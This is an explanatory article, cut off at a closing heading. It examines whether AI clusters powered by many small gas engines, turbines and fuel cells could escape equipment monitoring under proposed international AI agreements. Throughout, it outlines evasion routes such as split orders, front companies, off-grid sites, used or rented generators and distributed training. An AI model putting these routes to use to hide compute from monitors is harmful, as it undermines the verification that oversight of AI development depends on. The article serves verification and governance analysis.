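# Gas engines, small turbines, fuel cells and batteries: can AI clusters powered by many small purchases escape monitoring?

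## On-site power for AI clusters and the idea of watching equipment makers

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized chips, wired together so that they can train or run an AI model as one machine. Some researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit such clusters or require their owners to report them. Any such agreement would have to deal with undeclared clusters, which their owners should have reported but did not. One proposed way to find them is equipment monitoring. A large cluster needs a lot of electricity, the machines that supply it are big and expensive, and few companies make the biggest ones. A monitor with access to those companies' orders, sales and deliveries might therefore learn that somebody is building a cluster, and where.

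Since 2024, however, AI developers have increasingly powered their data centers with smaller machines: natural gas piston engines, small gas turbines and fuel cells, usually alongside batteries. Many more companies sell these. Whether a buyer could power a large cluster through many small purchases without a monitor noticing depends first on what the machines are, how long they take to arrive, and how many other buyers there are.

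### Why power might give a cluster away

Researchers usually measure a cluster's size in "H100-equivalents", where one is the amount of computing hardware that matches a single Nvidia H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts (MW). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. Both figures are based on Nvidia's specification for a server full of H100s, and the first is rounded. Neither includes much power for cooling, which adds to the total draw.

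The load is also unusually constant from hour to hour. The chips are expensive and soon outdated, so owners run them day and night, whereas an office or a shop uses much less power after closing time. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the resulting signature as a high, flat load that changes little over the day. Within the hour, though, the load fluctuates. The U.S. Department of Energy points out that the chips in a training cluster work in tightly coordinated cycles, so their demand rises and falls together, sometimes fast enough to cause problems for nearby power plants.

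Cryptocurrency mines, chip factories, paper mills and metal smelters also draw a flat load of 10 MW or more, so such a load does not prove that a site is an AI cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 mining sites in the United States alone, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW, and an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low. Power use can therefore narrow a search for AI clusters but cannot identify them on its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check whether any has been secretly converted into a data center.

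The electricity supply that monitors would look for is also shrinking. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year. At that rate, the work of 100,000 H100s, which needs 130 MW today, would need about 50 MW on chips two years newer. If a treaty set a fixed limit on computing power, monitors would have to detect smaller power plants each year to enforce it.

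An AI cluster that generates its own electricity does not appear in the records of electric utilities, the obvious place to look for a large flat load. For that reason, Koopmanschap and Barten consider concealment from this kind of monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale." They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation may make the practice look normal. But these clusters still need generators, so monitors could watch the companies that make them.

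### The proposal to watch suppliers

Equipment monitoring is a proposal. No treaty requires it, and no agency runs such a system today.

An early version of this idea appears in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which examines how far nuclear inspection methods would carry over to AI chips. For finding undeclared data centers, Baker lists satellite images, short-notice inspections of suspect sites, and monitoring purchases of equipment that data centers need. The list is expressly an illustration of what could work, not a policy recommendation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds customs records and the tracking of large payments, mainly with chips in mind. It also describes how these methods could be evaded. Shell companies could hide the payments, and a data center inside a power plant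 could escape energy monitoring because large flows of electricity are normal there.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) write that suppliers' public statements and confidential documents could help reveal hidden data centers, because a data center contains many specialized components besides its chips. But they place this among 15 "supplementary" mechanisms, which they regard as either very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent. They include such mechanisms because evading one may expose the builder to another. For example, someone who hides a data center from satellites by putting it under water may have to hire one of the few firms that know how to do that, and the firm's employees could reveal the project.

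The same reasoning would apply to generators if only a few firms made them, which is nearly true of heavy-duty turbines. These are very large gas turbines of the sort that utilities buy, with outputs of up to roughly 400 MW. By Scher and Thiergart's figure, a turbine that size could run about 300,000 H100s, before allowing for cooling or spares. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's survey of data centers that build their own power plants, published by the research firm Cleanview, reports that GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries control roughly 80% of the market for the largest and most efficient models.

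These machines are also hard to move discreetly. The core of a heavy-duty turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and travels on special barges, rail cars and trailers, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a technical survey from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). Building, installing and testing the plant around it then takes 24 to 30 months. In July 2026, GE Vernova had a gas turbine backlog of 116 gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW) and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A secretive buyer would have to reserve a turbine under some name years before delivery.

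The shortage is already drawing in other makers. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026) describes the return of Ansaldo Energia, an Italian manufacturer, while the big three expand their own production. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea has started building a turbine in the largest class. According to Pandey and colleagues, it had booked 1.9 GW of orders to serve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by the end of 2025. Still, if AI clusters ran on heavy-duty turbines, a monitor would have few companies to contact.

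Mostly they do not. Of the 59 projects in Thomas's survey, only one planned to install heavy-duty turbines on its own site.

### Why developers turned to smaller machines

The first reason is time. A new data center in northern Virginia, the densest data-center market in the United States, can wait as long as seven years for a grid connection, according to Thomas. A developer who orders a heavy-duty turbine to avoid that wait has to join the waiting list for turbines.

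The second is money, because power costs little compared with waiting for it. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, a more recent SemiAnalysis study, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that a power plant for a self-supplied 1 GW data center typically costs about $5 billion. They estimate that the same gigawatt can bring in as much as $100 billion a year, at gross margins above 90%, when an AI company uses it to sell access to its models. On those numbers, the plant pays for itself in about 20 days. Older estimates, based on renting the computers out, were about $10 to $12 billion a year. Even at that level, a six-month delay costs more than the power plant.

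A third reason is reliability. If one unit fails, a plant with 20 units of 20 MW loses a twentieth of its output, while a plant with a single 400 MW turbine loses all of it. xAI showed that the approach could work in 2024, when it started its Colossus cluster in Memphis on truck-mounted generators, and others soon followed.

Scott Strazik, the chief executive of GE Vernova, which sells both large and small turbines, expects the shift to small units to be temporary. He told investors in October 2025 that large turbines are "just so much more economically efficient", as Good (2025) reported for S&P Global. He expected small units to run almost continuously for about five years, then become backup as heavy-duty turbines arrived. The smaller machines are the relevant ones for the next few years, but if Strazik is right, the big three will matter more to AI again in the 2030s.

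### Gas engines

A gas engine works like a car engine, but on a much larger scale. Each cylinder draws in a mixture of air and natural gas, a piston compresses it, the mixture burns and drives the piston back down, and the piston pushes out the exhaust. The pistons turn a shaft that drives a generator. Manufacturers sell the engine and generator together as a unit called a genset.

High-speed engines turn at 1,500 to 1,800 revolutions per minute and produce about 0.5 to 4.5 MW each. They are closely related to the diesel gensets that data centers have kept for backup for decades, which is one reason so many firms can make them. Well-known examples are the Jenbacher J624, made by the Austrian company INNIO, and Caterpillar's G3520. At the small end, the Texas firm Enchanted Rock sells half-megawatt gensets built around a V12 engine.

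Medium-speed engines turn at 500 to 1,000 revolutions per minute and produce about 5 to 20 MW each. Many are essentially ship engines. The Finnish firm Wärtsilä builds engines for both ships and power plants, and Pandey and colleagues note that a factory can make either. Running at lower speed reduces mechanical stress and maintenance costs, but the engines are large and heavy. An 11 MW engine is more than 45 feet long, and installing and commissioning medium-speed engines can take about ten months. High-speed gensets can arrive on trailers and start running within weeks.

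Gas engines and small turbines can both go from cold to full output in ten minutes or less. Engines lose less efficiency than turbines when they run at 50 to 80% of their capacity, which suits a plant that keeps some units in reserve.

Engineers express a machine's efficiency as a heat rate, the number of British thermal units (Btu) of fuel energy it needs to produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so dividing 3,412 by the heat rate gives the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity. One gas contract gives a rough figure for engines. Holbrook and colleagues report that a campus in Hubbard, Texas, has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of the engines on order there. At about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, that is about 8,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour, or an efficiency of about 40%.

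The drawback of gas engines is that a large site needs so many of them. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 Jenbacher engines. Each needs regular servicing, and the operator has to find enough mechanics, spare parts and land for them all.

### Aeroderivative and industrial turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it, and sends the hot stream through rows of blades that turn a shaft without pistons. Part of the shaft's power drives the compressor and the rest drives a generator.

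An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine that turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. GE Vernova's models descend from GE jet engines, Mitsubishi's from Pratt & Whitney's and Siemens Energy's from Rolls-Royce's. Data Center Frontier's *Aeroderivative Turbines Move to the Center of AI Data Center Power Strategy* describes how some packagers start with the core of a retired airliner's engine. Most units produce 30 to 60 MW. The two most common, GE Vernova's LM2500 and LM6000, are rated at about 34 and 57 MW. Because jet engines have to be light, the generator versions are compact, and some fit on two tractor trailers. The turbines reach full output in five to ten minutes, and installation usually takes two to four weeks.

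Industrial turbines run on the same principle but are designed for use on the ground. They usually burn at lower temperatures and have simpler parts, so they cost less to service, but they are somewhat less efficient and take about 20 minutes to reach full output. Units run from about 5 to 50 MW. The most common are the Siemens Energy SGT-800 and the Titan series of gas turbines from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. Thomas classes the Titans as aeroderivative, while Pandey and colleagues class them as industrial. The industrial label fits better because the Titans did not begin as aircraft engines. The smaller Titans travel on ordinary trucks, and crews can have them running within weeks.

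Both types waste much of their fuel's energy when they run alone, in what engineers call simple cycle. The exhaust is hot enough to boil water, and a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam that drives a second turbine. Pandey and colleagues put the best heavy-duty combined-cycle plants above 60% efficiency and say that the steam stage makes a plant 50 to 80% more efficient. These figures imply that a turbine alone converts roughly 33 to 40% of the fuel's energy. Owners can add a steam stage to small turbines too, but starting up then takes half an hour or more.

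### Solid-oxide fuel cells

A solid-oxide fuel cell makes electricity from natural gas without burning it. Air flows past one side of a thin ceramic layer and fuel past the other. On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes oxide ions, which can travel through the hot ceramic. On the fuel side, the ions combine with hydrogen that the system has extracted from the natural gas. This reaction releases the electrons, which flow back to the air side through an external circuit as electric current. The cell also produces water, carbon dioxide and heat.

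Bloom Energy, a Californian company, has nearly all the data-center orders for fuel cells. It stacks cells into units of about one kilowatt, groups those into modules of about 65 kilowatts, and packages the modules as a 325-kilowatt generator. A buyer who wants 300 MW receives more than 900 of these generators, which sit on precast concrete pads. Installation and electrical work take only weeks.

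Pandey and colleagues put a fuel cell's heat rate at 6,000 to 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, an efficiency of about 49 to 57%. That is close to the efficiency of a combined-cycle plant and well above that of a small turbine or an engine. Because a fuel cell has no flame, it also produces very little nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that often decides how hard an air permit is to get. But fuel cells cost about twice as much to buy as the alternatives, and each stack wears out in five or six years. Large fuel-cell plants are also new. At the end of 2025 the largest in operation were in the tens of megawatts, and developers have since ordered plants of 900 MW and more.

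### What the machines cost and how long they take to arrive

In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues put the all-in cost of engines and aeroderivative turbines at $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt of capacity, with industrial turbines slightly cheaper. Prices have risen since. Bot Mutiny's *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report from November, gives $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt for new turbines.

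Some analysts give much lower figures because they count only the turbine. The law firm Foley & Lardner cites a forecast by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie of $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, up 195% from 2019. A plant also needs transformers, switchgear and controls (called "balance of plant"), as well as foundations and labor.

Delivery times have risen even more than prices, at least for turbines. In October 2025, Good reported waits of 12 to 18 months for new aeroderivative turbines. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues gave 18 to 36 months for aeroderivative turbines, 12 to 36 for industrial turbines and 15 to 24 for engines. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues found turbines sold out, with the first open slots after 2030. That same month, in *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power*, Robb (2026) gave 2032 as the delivery date for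 new gas turbine orders and described developers buying boilers and steam turbines instead.

The newest figures come from the November Reuters report. Aurora Tenorio of Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a new turbine in the United States at about six years. That average covers all sizes, so it is only a loose guide to the wait for aeroderivative models. For small industrial turbines, Dan Poole of the firm ReflowX told Reuters that new 14.5 MW units from Solar Turbines would take five years. The waits are long because orders exceed what factories can build. Wood Mackenzie counted 110 GW of turbine orders worldwide at the end of 2025, while factories can build 60 to 70 GW a year, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026).

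Engines and fuel cells are still available sooner than turbines, whose delivery dates now extend into the 2030s. In January 2026, the developer of the Monarch campus in West Virginia ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar gensets for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027, a wait of 8 to 19 months. The cloud company Nebius signed for 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells in May 2026 and expected to start using them by the end of the year. These are only two contracts, and other buyers may wait longer. Bloom's factory could make about 1 GW a year when Thomas wrote, and the company was trying to double that by the end of 2026.

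| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | All-in cost per kW, Dec 2025 | Wait in Dec 2025 | Newest evidence on the wait | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed gas engine | 0.5–4.5 MW | about 40% | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | 8–19 months (one 2 GW order) | weeks |
| Medium-speed gas engine | 5–20 MW | about 40% | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | – | up to 10 months |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 33–40% | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | about 6 years (average for all gas turbines) | 2–4 weeks |
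| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 33–40% | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | about 5 years (14.5 MW unit) | weeks |
| Solid-oxide fuel cell | 0.325 MW | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 | – | under a year (one 328 MW order) | weeks |

The gap between engines and turbines has two main causes. Turbine blades work in extreme heat, so they need special nickel alloys and very exact machining, which limits production. Engines run cooler, at 600 to 700°C, and consist mostly of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. Utilities also compete for turbines but seldom buy engines. Engine makers have responded by expanding. Caterpillar is raising its large-engine output to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Prompt U.S. Engine Manufacturing Buildout* describes new construction at engine plants across the United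 States. According to Holbrook and colleagues, new orders for AI data centers have shifted sharply towards engines as a result. This shift makes it harder to track clusters through turbine sales.

Most of these plants also include a battery system, which stores electricity but does not generate it. The batteries supply or absorb power when the computers' demand changes faster than an engine or turbine can follow.

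### Behind the meter and off the grid

People in the industry often use "behind-the-meter" and "off-grid" interchangeably. The meter sits where a customer's wires join the public grid, so behind-the-meter power is any electricity generated on the customer's side of that point. "Off-grid" is narrower and means the site has no operating connection to the grid.

Many sites are neither fully off-grid nor fully dependent on the grid. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of its own generators and permission to draw up to 250 MW from the grid. It normally runs on its own power, but if every generator failed, it would have to shed at least three quarters of its load. Another site might export surplus power but never import any, and it would not be off-grid either because its machines stay electrically connected to the network. A grid-connected site can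 also open a switch and run on its own for a while, which engineers call islanding.

A site's grid connection can also change over time. Many developers use their generators as bridge power until the utility is ready, then keep them as backup. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run on 813 small gensets with no grid connection for its first five years, after which the local utility may connect the plant to its system. This matters to a monitor because a utility has a record of every customer with a working connection, even one that hardly uses it, but has no such record of an off-grid site.

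### How much of this power exists

As of mid-2026, Thomas counted 59 data centers in the United States that planned to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, 92% of it announced since the start of 2025. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of firm orders with manufacturers for behind-the-meter AI power, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. Only about 2 GW was running in mid-2026, and both Thomas and Holbrook's team expected about 3 GW by the end of the year.

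These totals cover different stages, and none is a subset of another. Of the 90 GW of plans that Cleanview counted, about 60% were announcements and early proposals, another 36% had permits, and about 1% was under construction. A plan may have no customer and no machines. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found that satellite images showed no noticeable activity there for months, because the company had not signed a tenant. Thomas's figures for manufacturers also imply that Cleanview could identify the equipment for only about 27 GW of the 90 GW.

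The 75 GW figure covers only binding orders that SemiAnalysis can tie to an AI project, not announcements. It is the more relevant number for equipment monitoring because it is roughly the volume of sales that a monitor would have to sort through. But most of those machines have yet to arrive, and some of the projects will fail, so their machines will become available for resale. The two counts also come from different months, at a time when a single quarter could add 20 GW.

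The two forecasts of 3 GW use different measures of capacity, so they agree less than they seem to. Thomas uses the generators' nameplate capacity, which is the maximum output for which the maker rates them. Holbrook and colleagues use IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. (Later in the article, they also write as though the 3 GW were already running.) The two measures can differ greatly because a plant that has to match the grid's reliability needs spare generators. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a site that needs 200 MW and installs 26 engines of 11 MW each, or 286 MW in all, so that some can fail or undergo repairs while the rest keep running. This extra capacity is called overbuild.

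The Shackelford County site has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computers because of the overbuild and the cooling. At that ratio, 3 GW of generators would serve only about 1.8 GW of computers. The ratio also helps to explain why a plant for 1 GW of computing costs $5 billion, which looks high next to the costs per kilowatt in the table. Such a plant has roughly 1.6 GW of generators, at about $3,000 per kilowatt.

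Even fewer projects qualify if the count includes only those where on-site generation is the main supply. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge, which in July 2026 tracked just 12 such projects, with 10.6 GW announced. The article also reports that a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours and fell back on diesel generators, and it quotes the energy investor Jigar Shah calling the whole approach "a flimsy way to deploy AI". Thomas estimates that 13 GW could be in operation by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant keeps to its schedule, but as little as 5 GW if many slip.

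The US grid supplied about 64.4 GW to data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). The 2 to 3 GW now running behind the meter is less than a twentieth of that.

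## The opposing views and what each rests on

No published study appears to directly address whether a monitor would notice a large AI cluster powered by many small generators. Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements have written about electricity, suppliers, satellite images and chips, and market analysts have counted on-site power plants, but nearly all of them did so for other purposes. Their work suggests four different answers. The first is that small machines leave a monitor with little to watch. The second is that a monitor could still count the purchases. The third is that the purchases hardly matter, because anyone with satellite images can see the finished site. The fourth is that a monitor should track chips instead of power.

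Only the first two views contradict each other outright. Someone could believe that small generators are untraceable but that this is harmless because chips are easy to track.

### Small machines leave little to watch

The argument that small generators open a gap has four premises:

1. Many companies make or resell suitable engines, turbines and fuel cells, so a monitor cannot cover the market by watching a few of them.
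2. Factories, hospitals, oil fields and ordinary data centers buy the same machines. A buyer can make each order look like one of theirs, if necessary by dividing a large purchase among several sellers or several front companies.
3. A cluster with no working grid connection does not appear in a utility's customer records.
4. Whatever other traces the plant leaves, such as permits, gas deliveries and its appearance from above, are missing or too ordinary to attract attention.

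Ordinary-looking orders spread across many sellers would be enough to defeat equipment monitoring. The claim that a cluster could go unnoticed altogether is much stronger, because permits, gas records and photographs would also have to fail to reveal it. People who worry about small generators do not always distinguish between the two claims.

Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to this view, but they support only the premise about the grid. They call concealment straightforward, by which they mean concealment from a search of utility records. They do not discuss where the owner gets the generators or whether the sale leaves a record. The premises about sellers and orders are inferences from the equipment market.

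Their analysis does show what a monitor loses when a site leaves the grid. They value utility records mainly as a complement to satellite images, because the two fail in different ways. A building that looks like a warehouse may still draw a suspicious amount of electricity. Without the records, a monitor has to rely more on the images. The loss is smaller when the government is hostile, because searching utility records requires the utility's cooperation, which such a government would probably refuse anyway.

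The gap may also widen with time. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: making sure declared chips are used within the rules, keeping new chips away from undeclared sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because better algorithms let a smaller cluster do the same dangerous work. A smaller cluster also needs fewer generators, so its owner has fewer purchases to explain.

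### The purchases can still be counted

The opposite view starts from the same market and stresses its total volume:

1. A large cluster needs so many small machines that the whole purchase is big, even though each machine is not.
2. Few companies can deliver that many machines on time, even if many others can sell a handful.
3. Manufacturers, dealers, installers and service firms keep records that the buyer cannot erase.
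4. A monitor can connect those records to each other and to a site, even when the buyer uses intermediaries.

The best evidence for this comes from commercial trackers. SemiAnalysis and Cleanview follow on-site power project by project, matching machines to developers and locations. They do this without any legal power to demand order books, so a monitor with that power should be able to do at least as well.

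However, the trackers mostly follow developers who are not hiding. Developers looking for tenants and investors want publicity, and those who expect to operate for decades have good reason to apply for permits in their own names. Trackers also cannot count the projects they miss. Their work is therefore good evidence that ordinary purchases leave a trail, but weak evidence about a buyer who tries to erase it. Neither firm collects its data to verify treaties, so this view, too, is inferred from work done for another purpose.

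Only one proposal, the short forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, appears to name generators among the purchases that a monitor should track. It is modeled on anti-money-laundering work, in which investigators combine many weak signs of wrongdoing. The hardware purchases it lists are AI chips, memory, racks, cooling equipment and generators. It also suggests looking for shell companies, orders that a buyer has split between several firms, new leases, building permits, job advertisements and unusual water use. It does not distinguish small generators from large ones.

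The author calls the idea "very raw" and says the suggested data sources came from a GPT model. Those sources need work. For hardware purchases, the post names two databases of public tenders, one European and one American, and neither would normally record a private company's order for gas engines. Combining records is a more useful idea because it addresses split orders. Five modest orders might look normal to five sellers, but not to a monitor who can see that the same people own all five buyers and that one of the buyers has just leased a large plot of land.

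### The finished site is visible anyway

A monitor who can find the cluster itself may not need to know who sold it generators. This argument has more premises than its simplicity suggests:

1. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat has to stand outdoors.
2. On-site power makes a site more conspicuous, because it adds generators, exhaust stacks and usually a gas connection.
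3. Analysts can tell an AI data center from other industrial sites, or can at least shorten the list enough for inspectors to visit the rest.
4. Hiding all of this costs more, or takes longer, than a violator will accept.
5. Finding the site once construction has begun leaves enough time to act.

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies the AI industry, thinks the popular comparison between large AI projects and the Manhattan Project is misleading, because an AI project would be much harder to keep secret. Its explainer, *What you need to know about AI data centers*, bases this view partly on heat. Engineers pack AI chips close together so that the chips can exchange data quickly, and one rack of them can use about ten times as much power as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot carry off that much heat efficiently, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips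 and passes the heat to water. Chillers or cooling towers then release the heat outside, and because they need open air, satellites can see them. Construction also involves thousands of workers from many firms, and nobody can vet them all.

This argument concerns gigawatt-scale sites in the context of corporate security, and the owners of those sites did not try to disguise them. The same is true of the sites in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which treats images as an independent check on the incomplete information the public gets about data centers.

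*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* applies the argument to governments that might cheat. According to its commentary, satellites should be able to pick out large data centers by their footprint, heat and electrical substations. It also says the power supply would give away a large site, because transmission lines are visible even in publicly available images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would itself be visible.

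That reasoning assumes that the electricity comes from off site, but a cluster with its own gas engines needs no transmission line. The argument applies to such a cluster only if a field of generators and a gas pipeline are about as conspicuous as a row of pylons. This is plausible, but the draft treaty contains no argument for it.

Timing is the other weak point. Buyers order generators before they reach the site, so a monitor who sees the order can get an earlier warning than one who waits for photographs. Small machines then leave less time to respond, since crews can install many of them within weeks. The draft treaty tries to allow for fast-moving cases by requiring a country that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A request for an inspection can follow. If a monitor could act that fast, a late discovery might be good enough.

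In practice, people who search for data centers combine images with paperwork. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a description of an analysis that uses gas turbine permits alongside images of cooling equipment. Tracking purchases and looking for sites are competing approaches only if a monitor can't do both.

### Chips are the better thing to track

The last view accepts that power may be hard to follow and denies that this matters much:

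1. Every AI cluster needs AI chips, whereas generators have countless other uses.
2. Only a few companies can make the chips, or the parts and machines that their production requires.
3. A monitor can follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site and notice when one goes missing.
4. Chips that escape this system, because someone bought them earlier, smuggled them or made them in secret, are too few to matter, or the monitor can find them by other means.

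The second premise has strong support, because advanced chips depend on fewer suppliers than any type of generator does. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe the industry, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the finest circuits.

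Scher and Thiergart make the fullest case for tracking chips, giving three arguments in an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Skeptics of monitoring argue first that a monitor may not be able to find the data centers that matter. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several distant sites, a method called distributed training. A government could split a forbidden cluster into groups of a few thousand chips, each with a power demand too ordinary to attract attention. The split might make training more expensive, but a determined state could afford that. A state that needed more power in one place could also turn to compact naval reactors, which some countries already run on ships and submarines.

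The second argument is that a rule covering every data center above a certain size would be a poor fit for an AI agreement, which regulates what people do with AI chips. The rule would also cover classified government networks and many buildings with no AI chips. Governments would resist some of those inspections, and inspectors who got in would still end up looking for chips. The third argument is the short supply chain.

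Scher and Thiergart compare chips with data centers in general as targets for monitoring and do not discuss generator sales, but their argument extends easily to them. A site too small to stand out by its power demand probably also needs only a small purchase of generators. However, they conclude that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data center construction, and that monitoring data centers may be enough for regulation within one country.

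Harack, Trager and colleagues take a similar position in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They deliberately assume that distributed training will work well, which means rules must cover small data centers too. They consider chips easier to control than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects. They expect intelligence gathering to reveal the "broad shape" of another state's activities, including its investments in power infrastructure, but not the details of what its computers are doing.

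The premise about chips outside the system is the weakest. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, monitors have to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement begins. But that search has to account for every existing AI chip, including those with unidentified owners. Under the draft treaty, monitors would look for these chips by checking several years of sales records and watching smuggling networks, which have already moved many chips into China. Secret chip factories are not realistic today, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to become easier to build if less advanced chips are enough for dangerous work.

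If chip tracking works, monitoring generator sales adds little. But if tracking misses a large stock of chips, the owner still has to power them, and a monitor has a second chance to find them through the owner's generator purchases. The argument for tracking chips therefore supports putting chip tracking first, but it doesn't justify ignoring power.

The four views also do not belong to separate camps. The draft treaty relies on satellites to find large sites, but its main safeguard is chip tracking. Aaron Scher helped write that treaty, the appendix on chips and the report by Harack and colleagues.

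### Where verification proposals place suppliers and energy

Koopmanschap and Barten classified the methods in eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification. Seven include a register of chip locations, six would track chip production, six would use satellites, and five would monitor power consumption. Only two include financial intelligence, the tracking of suspicious payments. The classification has no category for purchases of power equipment, although "sales records" appear in a general list of sources that could help locate a facility.

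Even the proposals that include power monitoring do not usually cover generators. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring as one of the methods a country can use without the suspect's permission. They describe obtaining grid data through espionage and installing devices that measure activity on the grid, neither of which would detect an off-grid cluster.

The customs and payment checks that Wasil and colleagues propose for chips come closer, because either could extend to generators. Customs analysts could look for imports that exceed what a country's declared sites need, though they would still miss an engine made and sold within one country. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite Blue Lantern, a program in which the US State Department checks on buyers of exported defense equipment before and after shipment. With a similar follow-up check on generators, a monitor could find out whether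 a machine is still where the seller sent it, which a monitor could not learn from an order book.

Among the longer papers, Scher and Thiergart come closest to describing equipment monitoring. Their catalogue of methods includes surveillance of "existing power grids and off-grid generation", and in a separate entry they suggest tracking payments for data center components. Together these would cover much of what equipment monitoring requires. But the entry on power is very brief and does not explain how anyone would survey off-grid generation. In its notes, they warn that a state might manage to generate substantial power covertly.

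Baker and colleagues treat supplier information as supplementary, in the same tier as satellite images and inspections of suspect sites, so their ranking does not support the view that images are better than purchase records. They put more trust in whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies for finding hidden data centers, but admit that the effectiveness of all three is unclear.

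Suppliers' staff are also possible whistleblowers, which complicates the argument that small purchases leave a gap in monitoring. A buyer who splits an order among ten sellers makes each order less remarkable, but also lets ten sets of salespeople, drivers and mechanics know that something is being built. Each of them knows less, and whether anyone would find an order odd enough to report depends on how common such orders are.

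The remaining proposals leave generators out of lists where they could easily have appeared. The draft treaty says inspectors should see the sales records of chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, but it names no maker of power equipment. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check nuclear programs. One is an itemized inventory of nuclear material, and the suggested AI version would list a data center's hardware, including its memory and cooling systems but not its generators.

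Krawec also describes the agency's Voluntary Reporting Scheme, under which countries can report nuclear transactions too small for the compulsory rules to cover. If generator sellers voluntarily reported small sales, a buyer could not avoid attention simply by keeping each order below a reporting limit. For AI, however, Krawec proposes that developers volunteer more information about their models.

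None of these works discusses equipment monitoring for small generators and rejects it. Most date from 2024 and 2025, when the move to on-site power was only beginning, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

### The facts in dispute

Seven questions of fact separate the views:

1. **How many companies would a monitor have to watch?** A long list of sellers favors the gap. If a few manufacturers supply most large projects, the purchases are countable despite the length of the list.
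2. **How large must an order be to stand out?** This depends on what other customers buy, and on whether a monitor can recognize several orders as one.
3. **Can a buyer avoid a recorded sale?** Renting generators, buying them second-hand or paying a power service company to run them could each keep the cluster's owner out of a manufacturer's books.
4. **What do permits and gas supply reveal?** An off-grid plant still burns fuel and emits pollution. If the resulting records are detailed and hard to avoid, the missing grid connection matters much less.
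5. **What can satellites and aircraft see, and how soon?** The case for relying on the finished site needs small generators to be visible and recognizable, and early enough for someone to respond.
6. **What do batteries change?** They can smooth out the rapid changes in demand that might mark a load as AI. They are also one more bulky purchase for a monitor to notice.
7. **How much of this could a government suppress?** A private violator has to deal with sellers, permit offices and gas companies that owe it nothing. A state may be able to silence all of them, and may own some of them.

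## How many companies a monitor would have to watch

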